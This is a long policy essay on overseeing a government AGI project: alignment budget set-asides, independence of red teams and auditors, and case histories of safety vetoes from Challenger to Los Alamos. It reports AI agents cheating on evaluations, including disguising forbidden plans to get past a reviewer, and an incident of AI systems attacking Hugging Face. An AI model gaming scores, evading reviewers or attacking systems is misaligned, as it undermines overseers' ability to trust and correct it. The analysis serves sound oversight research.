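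An AGI project could reserve compute for alignment research in roughly the way the US Energy Department already divides supercomputer time. The department's INCITE programme awards about 60 per cent of the hours on its most powerful open-science machines to researchers who compete for them. A reserve would be harder to maintain in an AGI project, because the people who lose hours to it would also run the machine.

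### How far can Congress fence the money?

Congress could give alignment research its own line in an appropriations act, the annual law that releases public money. A statute dating from 1809 allows an agency to spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. If Congress appropriated $5 billion for alignment research, the project could not lawfully spend that money on a power station.

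A weaker method is to give the project one lump sum and describe the intended split in a committee report. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), an agency had used a lump sum to fund a health programme for disabled Native American children, then ended the programme. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review that choice and that wishes expressed outside the statute did not bind the agency. An alignment budget that existed only in a committee report would have no more protection than that programme had.

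Even if alignment research has its own budget line, agencies can move the money elsewhere. Reprogramming moves money between activities within one account, and agencies usually notify the relevant committees or ask them first. A transfer moves money between accounts and needs statutory authority, which Congress gives the Pentagon every year. In 2019 the Pentagon used that authority to move $2.5 billion towards barriers on the Mexican border, although House committee leaders had objected. The Supreme Court let construction continue during the lawsuits. To prevent transfers out of an alignment line, Congress would have to exempt the line by name in the same act.

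The purpose rule does little to prevent relabelling, because auditors generally accept an expense that bears a logical relationship to the purpose of the appropriation. Monitoring a frontier model, or running almost any test on it, is logically related to alignment. The act would need its own definition of alignment research that lists what is excluded.

The project could also use the reserved money to replace its existing safety spending rather than add to it. Suppose it already spends $1 billion of its general budget on safety, and Congress adds a protected budget line of $1 billion. The director could spend the new money on safety and move the old $1 billion to training, leaving safety researchers with no more money than before. Some federal grants to states carry a "maintenance of effort" clause, which obliges the recipient to keep up its earlier spending, and an alignment budget line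 would need one too.

The amount a percentage set-aside reserves depends on which budget it applies to. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) devoted about 3 per cent of its genome budget to ethical, legal and social questions, and in 1993 Congress required at least 5 per cent. That share has funded decades of research. But it applied only to the budget of the NIH genome centre, so other institutes did not have to set aside any of the money they spent on genome research. If a reserve for alignment research were likewise tied to one agency's budget, an AGI project could shrink it by moving a training run to another agency.

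The other set-aside is for small businesses. Federal agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research have had to direct at least 3.2 per cent of it to small firms. The law exempts intelligence agencies and excludes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work from the calculation, so the exemptions cover the kinds of bodies that might build AGI. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2013 that eight of 11 participating agencies had not consistently met the requirement over six years. The programme's legal authority lapsed in September 2025 when Congress did not renew it in time.

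Reserving a share of only the public money may leave too little for alignment research. In the partnership that Harris and Harris propose, private investors would fund much of the capabilities work. If they put in $90 billion and the government $10 billion, a reserve of 20 per cent of the public money would be $2 billion, or 2 per cent of the total. The project would need reserve rules for both money and compute, and both would have to count private contributions.

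### What would the compute buy?

Until recently, alignment research was arguably shorter of people than of chips, because a team of 25 can think of only so many experiments. The automated researcher that Superalignment set out to build would ease this shortage by using compute to do some of the researchers' work, and a limited version now exists.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small models. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and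 trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip.

Three to five public tests measured each fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If training raised a model's score from 40 to 70 per cent, the method closed half the gap to the maximum of 100. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so they could not ignore a difficult test. A method failed if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further test stayed hidden from them entirely.

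The top method for every fault improved the model on the hidden test, and the methods that Chen and colleagues tested on models up to 4.7 times larger still worked. They also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same tests. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people proposed methods, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favors the agents. Each person had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy results. A more informative finding is that starting an agent from a human idea made no measurable difference.

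In a trial closer to what an AGI project would need, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only around 2,400 examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score covers only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the score.

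Monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents re-ran an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They caution that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

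This work took little compute or money. About 150 half-hour training runs use 75 chip-hours, which a reserve of 20,000 chips can supply in under 15 seconds. Five agents working for 48 hours, at roughly $4 an hour each, cost less than $1,000. For faults that a quick test can measure, an AGI project would get most of the benefit from a tiny reserve.

Other faults may appear only when a model works unsupervised for days, and testing for these would use up a reserve quickly. Suppose one experiment needs 1,000 chips for two weeks, or 336,000 chip-hours. With 20 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster, the safety teams could run about 43 of these a month. With 2.2 per cent, the share a fixed pledge leaves after compute has tripled annually for two years, they could run fewer than five. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier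 to get. They also point out that an agent cannot optimise against a failure that nobody has written a test for.

Automated researchers could make a reserve look better spent than it is. They can raise scores on measurable faults every week, and a director under pressure would be glad to show Congress the results. The rule might therefore need to set a minimum portion of the reserve for problems that lack a good test.

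### Research without the power to stop

Even a fully protected reserve does not ensure that anyone acts on the research it funds. If a safety team with a fifth of the chips finds that the new model deceives its supervisors, and no one has to act on the finding, the next training run can still go ahead. In 1992, a House committee made a similar criticism of the genome project's ethics programme, arguing that it paid for studies but had no adequate way to turn them into policy.

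The complaint has less force when the research produces a fix. If 2,400 training examples would remove a fault without making the model worse, the project's leaders have no reason to refuse them, and the researchers don't need a veto. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal, if alignment proves as hard as the pessimists fear, a government project might also uncover "a non-speculative basis for shutting it all down". A president is more likely to accept a halt because of an experiment than because of an argument. But this is weak protection when the experiment is ambiguous and the delay would be long, and in those cases the researchers would need someone with stop authority.

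That authority depends just as much on the research. A board that can refuse a training run but has no science to guide it must either refuse indefinitely or approve on a guess. Any lead the project holds over its rivals gives researchers useful time only if they have chips. Congress could forbid the board to consider a request to scale up until auditors had confirmed that the safety teams received their full share since the last gate, so that diverting the reserve to speed up one training run would delay the next.

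## How independent could red teams and auditors be inside a classified project?

A safety board would get most of its information about a model from the people who built it. The board's own staff could check some of the builders' claims, but someone inside the project also has to look for faults that the builders missed or preferred not to mention. A classified project would lack the informal scrutiny that AI companies get, so it would have to appoint people to look for these faults, and it might well prefer people it could control.

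### Four different jobs

In the earlier example, a model passed 30,000 tests without trying to escape. A compliance auditor would check that the engineers ran all the tests and recorded the results honestly. A red team would attack the tests themselves, perhaps by training a second model to behave well only when it recognises a test and seeing whether anyone notices. A risk analyst would estimate how much danger remained despite the good result. If an engineer thought they had all missed something, a dissent panel would hear the objection.

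Hastings-Woodhouse assigns both red-teaming and compliance checks to a single internal audit team. She models it on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which tries to show through experiments how the company's alignment methods and tests could fail. She thinks such a team is especially important in AI because a superficial fix can hide a deeper fault.

Compliance auditing and red teaming suit different people, though. Auditors check records and who signed them, while red teamers need to know how models fail, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people with both AI and audit expertise are rare. Combining the jobs also creates a conflict of interest, because a team that has just certified the project's tests will be reluctant to show that they don't work.

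The US government already has auditors who could check the project's compliance. A 1978 law lets inspectors general inside federal agencies read records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could cover it. The Secretary of Defense sends that office's findings to Congress twice a year and must publish them within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security. GAO, Congress's audit office, could also review the project, as it did in 2021 with Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme.

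Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has the expertise to stress-test an AGI project. She suggests a special inspector general, like those the government set up for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue after the 2008 financial crisis. A special inspector general might still lack access, because the inspector general law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an audit that involves intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, as long as Congress learns of it. Much of an AGI project could fall into those categories, so the statute creating the office would need to leave that power out.

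The risk-monitoring team would only estimate danger, with no say in the response. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 report, mostly about hazardous chemicals, in which the National Research Council warned that people who weigh the costs and benefits of a hazard may let those judgements bias their measurement of it. The council wanted a clear conceptual distinction between the two tasks but did not recommend separate staffs, because they might stop talking to each other. She would separate them anyway because the stakes are so high, and have them meet regularly, perhaps weekly, to share information.

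At each checkpoint, this team would estimate the probability of every bad outcome that the next step could cause, and of catastrophe overall. It would also forecast the risk several steps ahead, because a board that votes on one step at a time could easily lose sight of the total risk. If the board accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each of 20 checkpoints, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

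The estimates would be shaky, though Hastings-Woodhouse expects forecasts for the next step to be better than long-range ones. She also suggests that the team could use the project's own models as forecasters if the board approved. That seems unwise for questions about the models' own safety, because a misaligned model could bias estimates of its own danger.

### A complaint that someone has to answer

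The State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department all have channels for staff to disagree with official policy. Some channels only make sure that leaders know about the disagreement. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI project's channel to have a panel examine complaints and try to resolve them, an approach agencies tend to use for technical disagreements.

Her main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "Differing Professional Opinions" process. An employee who believes a reactor has a safety fault can submit a case to three reviewers, who ideally know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal their decision. In an AGI project, members of the audit team could act as the reviewers.

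Fear of retaliation has often stopped people from using such channels, and agencies have occasionally retaliated even though their rules forbid it. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let a surrogate argue the case so the employee could stay anonymous. This would work less well in a classified project. If a complaint concerns a log that only four people had clearance to read, the manager has only four suspects even if a surrogate presents the case. The panel could make the employee harder to identify by requesting a large batch of logs, most of them irrelevant.

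She sets no deadline for the panel, so a three-month training run could finish before the panel answers a complaint about it. The engineer could use the emergency pause in the meantime, but only for an hour without senior approval. A sensible rule would give the panel a few days to answer any complaint about a run in progress, and send the complaint to the board if the panel missed the deadline.

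The law would only partly protect people who complain. Contractors who report serious dangers have been protected since 2013, first under a pilot programme and permanently since 2016. It is unclear whether the Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who use dissent channels, so the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants Congress to name those channels in the Act. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the contractor law would need the same amendment, since contractors could make up much of the project's staff.

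A project run by an intelligence agency would have a bigger gap in whistleblower protection, because the contractor law exempts those agencies. Their staff have separate protections, but the executive branch enforces them. An engineer who accused the project's leaders of hiding a danger would therefore rely on the branch running the project to punish any retaliation.

### Five tests of independence

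A team can be independent in one way and not in another, so the label "independent" on an organisation chart means little. It helps to ask who appoints the team's members, who pays them, who grants them access, who can publish or brief Congress, and who can dismiss them.

The table gives likely answers for three kinds of body inside a classified American project. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, the UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department, and METR is a non-profit research group.

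| Test | Internal team | Government institute (CAISI or the UK institute) | Outside evaluator (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its people? | The project's director | Its parent department | Its own managers |
| Who pays? | The project | Taxpayers, through the parent department | Mostly donors |
| Who grants access? | The director, as part of the job | The project, unless a law or the president requires it | The project, by agreement |
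| Who can publish or brief Congress? | Only the project's leaders | The parent department, within secrecy rules | METR, except for anything classified or covered by its agreement |
| Who can dismiss it? | The director | The parent department or the president; for the UK institute, Washington can only shut it out | The project can shut it out but cannot close it |

An internal team does worst on every test of independence except access, which is what a red team needs most. METR could keep its own staff and funding, but it would see only what the project showed it. CAISI is a weaker compromise than it might seem, because its head and the project's director both ultimately answer to the same president. A US president could not dismiss anyone at the UK institute, but its staff would need American permission to enter the building.

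The right to brief Congress may also be weaker than it looks. In November 2026 President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks for information about their work, and to coordinate the response with the White House, according to a news item beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. This instruction could apply to an outside evaluator with a federal contract.

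Legal limits on dismissal can fail too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an internal tester with unusually strong legal independence. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed, such as the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The office checks whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions, much as an AGI project's red team would check safeguards.

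Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director and the office's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the director can take concerns straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval.

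The director approves the test plan and test budget for each major weapon before operational tests begin. Afterwards the director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot make a final decision to begin full production until the congressional defence committees have this report. The committees must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but cannot edit the report.

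The director can report that a weapon does not work but cannot stop the Pentagon from ordering thousands. If the Pentagon starts using a weapon before it makes the production decision, the U.S. Code requires the report "as soon as practicable", which could be after troops have taken the weapon into combat. An AGI project that copied this clause could use a model in its own research before receiving the red team's report.

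Other parts of the law would be worth copying. Employees of a weapon's manufacturer generally cannot take part in its operational tests, and computer simulations alone do not count as operational testing. The funding rules would need changing. The programme under test pays for its own tests, which gives its managers a reason to want fewer of them, although the director must approve their test plan.

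On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 people, and the order would leave 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The cut to authorised civilian posts, not all of which were filled, was deeper, from 126 to 30.

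Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order also ended contractor support within seven days and was supposed to save $300 million a year. Staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The office lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when they dealt with the armed services. Their more junior replacements must also oversee individual weapons.

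GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff told auditors that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because work by the contractor that managed the database had stopped. The office had fewer secure rooms too, which made it harder to oversee anything classified. Almost everything in an AGI project would be classified, so a director could weaken a red team just by giving it too little secure workspace.

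Some of the damage is uncertain. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after barely changing for several years, but Military Times reports that some dropped off because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The office set up new units for cyber and space weapons and staffed them faster than most of its other teams. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but found no confirmed case of this happening. A year may be too short for a case to be confirmed, and an office with fewer testers is less likely to find one.

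In a November 2025 speech defending faster weapons programmes, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His point was that troops are also in danger if a useful weapon arrives late. The head of an AGI project could similarly argue that a slow red team puts the country at risk from a faster rival, without disputing any of the team's findings.

Congress has objected, with little effect so far. Its defence authorisation law for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Congress also asked the office to explain within 60 days how the reorganisation had affected testing, but had received no explanation by May 2026. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), two Democratic lawmakers argued that the Pentagon was not meeting the funding requirement. As War on the Rocks'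 *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* points out, Congress cannot legally enforce such requirements against an executive that refuses to comply. It can only respond by cutting funds, holding investigations or impeaching.

The office's power to publish has also weakened. By 31 July 2026 it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, although the law requires an unclassified version. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. Critics see the removal as an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

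The official's worry is plausible, since facts that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined. It would apply even more to an AGI project, where a report of a successful attack could show an enemy how to repeat it. If Congress wanted regular reports from the red team, it would probably have to accept classified ones and make sure enough of its members and staff had clearance to read them.

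The office's authority over a programme also depends on how the Pentagon labels it. The fast-track route for new weapons falls outside the office's formal mandate, and as of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. Its staff worry that the armed services could use the route to avoid required tests. GAO asks whether the law needs to explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. Without that requirement, a classified AGI project might escape oversight by the Pentagon's main independent tester altogether. A law for the project's own red team should define the team's authority by what a model can do or how much computation went into it, so that nobody could avoid a test by calling a training run a prototype.

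### Outside evaluators at the AI companies

AI companies have recently given outsiders a closer look at their systems. After OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack and on the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR called its work a "brief independent investigation" of the systems' behaviour and reasoning. It counted the AI agents involved and the messages they exchanged, and judged what the agents had been trying to achieve. Outsiders could hardly have done this without internal logs, which customers never see.

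The access came after the event and covered only one incident, and OpenAI could have refused it. OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the attack quiet, because Hugging Face had disclosed it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own systems were probably responsible. If a model in a classified project attacked another government computer, secrecy rules would apply to both the attacker and the victim, and perhaps nobody outside would learn enough to demand an investigation.

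In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which AI companies would embed third-party evaluators. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed, and Sam Altman pledged the same month that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could see problems as they arose instead of reconstructing them from logs weeks later.

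OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other groups followed in November. Apollo's questions about covert subversion are the right ones for a red team. But the agreements cover future work, so they can't yet show whether an embedded group will get everything it asks for or publish a finding that its host dislikes.

The pledges were also voluntary, so the company still decides whom to admit. A group that depends on its host for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if donors pay the group's salaries. An evaluator who resigned in protest would at least make headlines, but a classified project would remove that protection.

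### Getting outsiders through the door

Secrecy would make access much harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the likely conditions: sealed buildings with no outside network connections, no personal electronic devices, and laboratories divided so that few people can enter more than one. An auditor would need to be one of those few. A red team confined to a single laboratory might test a model thoroughly without knowing which military systems another team planned to connect it to.

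Background checks can take months or years, so the project could not bring in an outside group soon after an alarming result. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never be cleared. The project would need to choose and clear its evaluators before it trained anything dangerous.

Strict security leaves some room for outsiders. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights. The tightest rules would apply only to the small groups that work directly on those models. A red team could send prompts to a model and read its logs on a machine inside the secure site without being able to copy the weights. Some experiments, such as retraining the model to see whether its good behaviour survives, would need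 more access, but the project's own engineers could run them while the evaluators watched.

Secret agencies have also accepted intrusive checks when they feared leaks. After Edward Snowden disclosed classified documents in 2013, the National Security Agency required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and ran independent audits to find breaches of its security rules. An AGI project could use the same methods to find unsafe experiments. But the agency adopted those checks to protect its own secrets, whereas an AGI project might resist a red team whose findings could slow it down.

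Clearances would also give the government an easy way to remove an evaluator. It could withdraw one person's clearance without changing METR's staff or funding, and American courts rarely review such decisions. An outside group would therefore be safer with several cleared members than with one, since withdrawing all their clearances just before a gate would be hard to present as routine.

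## How have safety vetoes fared in state programmes under mission pressure?

A red team that keeps its access can still be overruled. Specialists in government programmes have often wanted to stop work that their leaders wanted to finish, and official investigators have reconstructed some of these disputes in detail. Five of them concern two space shuttle accidents, a British patrol aircraft, the American submarine fleet and a plutonium plant in New Mexico. The work stopped or waited for evidence only in the submarine and plutonium cases.

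### Challenger: a contractor withdraws its objection

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, after a freezing night in Florida. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

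Thiokol's engineers had discussed problems with the joints for years, especially in cold weather, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre. On a conference call the night before the launch, they warned Marshall that the rubber might be too cold to seal. The company advised in writing against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest flight so far. Marshall's managers attacked the reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked among themselves and then recommended launching.

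Thiokol had something close to a veto that evening, because a senior Marshall engineer said on the call that he would not launch against its advice. But its managers controlled that veto, rather than the engineers who understood the seals. NASA was a major customer, and it was far behind its own plans. It had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990.

The engineers later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas a launch review would normally require them to prove it was safe. They couldn't prove it was unsafe because seals had suffered heat damage on a flight at 75 °F as well as on the coldest flight, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The data to support their objection existed, but nobody on the call had put it together. When investigators later included the undamaged flights, they found heat damage on all four flights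 with seals at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 °F or above.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who gave final approval in Florida did not know about the 53-degree recommendation, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected after their managers gave way. It thought the officials would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. William Rogers, who led the commission, complained during the hearings that many people had in effect voted "maybe". He wanted a process that made them take a stand and recorded it, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported.

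NASA had safety staff, but no one invited them to the teleconference with Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, on the night before Challenger's 1986 launch. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". Some safety offices answered to the managers whose work they checked. Well before that night, NASA and Thiokol had also failed to fix the faulty booster joint, and each safe flight made it easier for them to treat the joint as an acceptable risk.

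NASA kept the shuttles on the ground for 32 months, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at headquarters.

### Columbia: what became of the independent authority

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and another seven people died. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get military photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests because they did not believe that foam could do serious damage. Once again engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and they did not have the photographs that might have shown it.

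The shuttle programme was short of money and people, and under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, wrote that NASA had cut the shuttle budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s, and that investigators found a "broken safety culture" in which safety lost out to cost and schedule. Safety staff got much of their funding from the programme whose decisions they were supposed to question. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

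The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (August 2003) called for two separate bodies. According to the executive summary reproduced by Spaceflight Now, a safety organisation would have line authority over all levels of safety oversight, and an independent technical authority would have complete control of the shuttle's requirements.

The technical authority's powers addressed the failures that had let the foam problem continue. It alone could grant waivers, permissions to depart from a requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The shuttle's design rules did not allow foam to strike it, yet the programme had kept launching after foam came off on many flights, including a large piece in October 2002. Under the proposal, the programme would have needed permission to do so from engineers who did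 not share its deadlines. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, according to Spaceflight Now.

In 2004 and 2005, NASA appointed senior engineers to control technical standards under the agency's chief engineer, but it later softened this arrangement. From 2006, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, reorganised the system and moved much of that authority into the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. Technical and safety officials could still reach the agency's leadership without going through the programme manager, but the administrator made the final decision.

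In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because of a remaining foam hazard. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later by leaving too little time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. Neither official appealed, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

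This was a much better process than the one in 1986. The person who made the decision heard the objections directly, and everyone could see who had made them. But the independent authority could not stop a launch that the administrator wanted. The safe landing doesn't show who was right, because Challenger had also landed safely nine times with the same joint design.

### SUBSAFE: no record, no certificate

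The US Navy took a stricter approach after its submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted the electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks to surface the submarine.

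During the submarine Thresher's last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14 per cent fell below standard, which suggests that Thresher had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy sent it to sea despite this warning.

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The programme aims only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the crew can bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Other organisations look after fire, weapons and reactor safety. Sullivan called mission success a "side benefit".

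A submarine needs SUBSAFE certification before its sea trials, and the Navy reviews it again before allowing unrestricted operations. The certificate covers design, materials, construction and testing. For each piece of work it covers, the shipyard must keep what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed weld form or a pressure test result. If the record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the weld, even if the welder was skilled. Anyone who later opens a certified system must sign for the work and show that they restored the system properly.

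Three separate offices share control. Programme managers handle cost and schedule. Technical specialists with formal warrants set the standards, and only they can approve exceptions, so a manager who is a month late can't relax a rule to save time. The SUBSAFE office manages the safety programme and audits everyone else, including Navy headquarters.

The last signature on a new submarine's certificate, however, comes from an insider, the executive who oversees submarine construction. That executive receives the file only after the technical and safety offices have approved it, and must confirm that everyone agrees and that any dissent has been resolved. In effect, either office can hold up the certificate.

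The Navy's submarine losses outside combat fell sharply after 1963. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines this way, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost only one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole drop, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats that spent much of their time on the surface among other ships.

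Scorpion also shows how an organisation under mission pressure can bypass a strict certification requirement. The Navy wanted its submarines at sea during the Cold War, so it shortened Scorpion's last overhaul, postponed the SUBSAFE work and limited how deep the submarine could dive instead. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The claim that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine still excludes Scorpion, because the Navy sent it to sea without a certificate.

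Standards slipped even in the certified fleet. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had started to treat hard requirements as goals. The Navy created the independent safety office only in September 1985, and the loss of Challenger four months later added urgency to the review. The Navy requires staff to attend annual training that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, so that they remember Thresher.

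### Nimrod: a safety case on paper

Britain's Ministry of Defence also required evidence of safety, called a safety case, before it let its Nimrod patrol aircraft fly, but hardly anyone examined the evidence properly. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed this danger and prevented the accident.

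The ministry's Nimrod project team had commissioned the safety case from BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design. BAE finished the work in 2004 with about 40 per cent of the hazards still marked "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was supposed to check the case as an independent adviser, but it gave its support without properly reading the reports. The project team then accepted the case.

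Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone had assumed an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and had treated the safety case as a way to document that assumption. The files recorded the hot duct, but analysts had rated the risk tolerable because they thought a fire there improbable.

The head of the project team could have refused to accept the case or recommended restrictions on flying. But the same person was responsible for both airworthiness and meeting budget targets, at a time when the ministry wanted to cut the cost of supporting its equipment by 20 per cent in five years. The aircraft were also in heavy use over Iraq and Afghanistan. Nobody had done the analysis that would have given a safety officer grounds to object, so there was no objection to overrule.

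Even after the accident, ministers rejected a coroner's call to ground the Nimrod fleet. The coroner, who had investigated the deaths, said in 2008 that the fleet had never been airworthy. Ministers relied on changes already made, including a ban on refuelling in the air, and Nimrods kept flying until 2010.

In April 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, a single regulator that writes the safety rules, audits those who fly and maintain military aircraft, and certifies new designs. Britain also began to name "duty holders", senior officers who are personally responsible for the risk to life in the aircraft they operate and must stop flying if they can't justify that risk. This makes it harder to spread responsibility for a decision across a committee. However, the authority is still part of the ministry, so it answers to the same minister who wants the aircraft.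 Haddon-Cave's criticism of QinetiQ also applies to any AGI project, because an outside evaluator that signs off a safety case without reading it gives false assurance.

### Los Alamos: a stop that lasted years

PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is where the United States makes plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and cuts up old ones to see how they are ageing. Putting too much plutonium too close together can start a chain reaction that releases a burst of deadly radiation. Criticality safety specialists calculate how much material each workstation can hold and in what arrangement.

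In June 2013 Los Alamos had two of these people left, when it thought it needed about 25, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016). The plant had 15 violations in the first half of 2013, about as many as in the whole of 2012, according to an article that LASG, a local campaign group, posted online.

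The laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, formally ordered the stop on Thursday, 27 June. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013), a weekly report by the safety board's staff at the site, names him as the person who paused the work. But he acted under pressure from Washington. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) recounts that four federal experts had gone to see Neile Miller, the acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. With two of them still in her office, she phoned McMillan and urged him to shut the facility. He was reluctant because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working, but the facility closed within a day.

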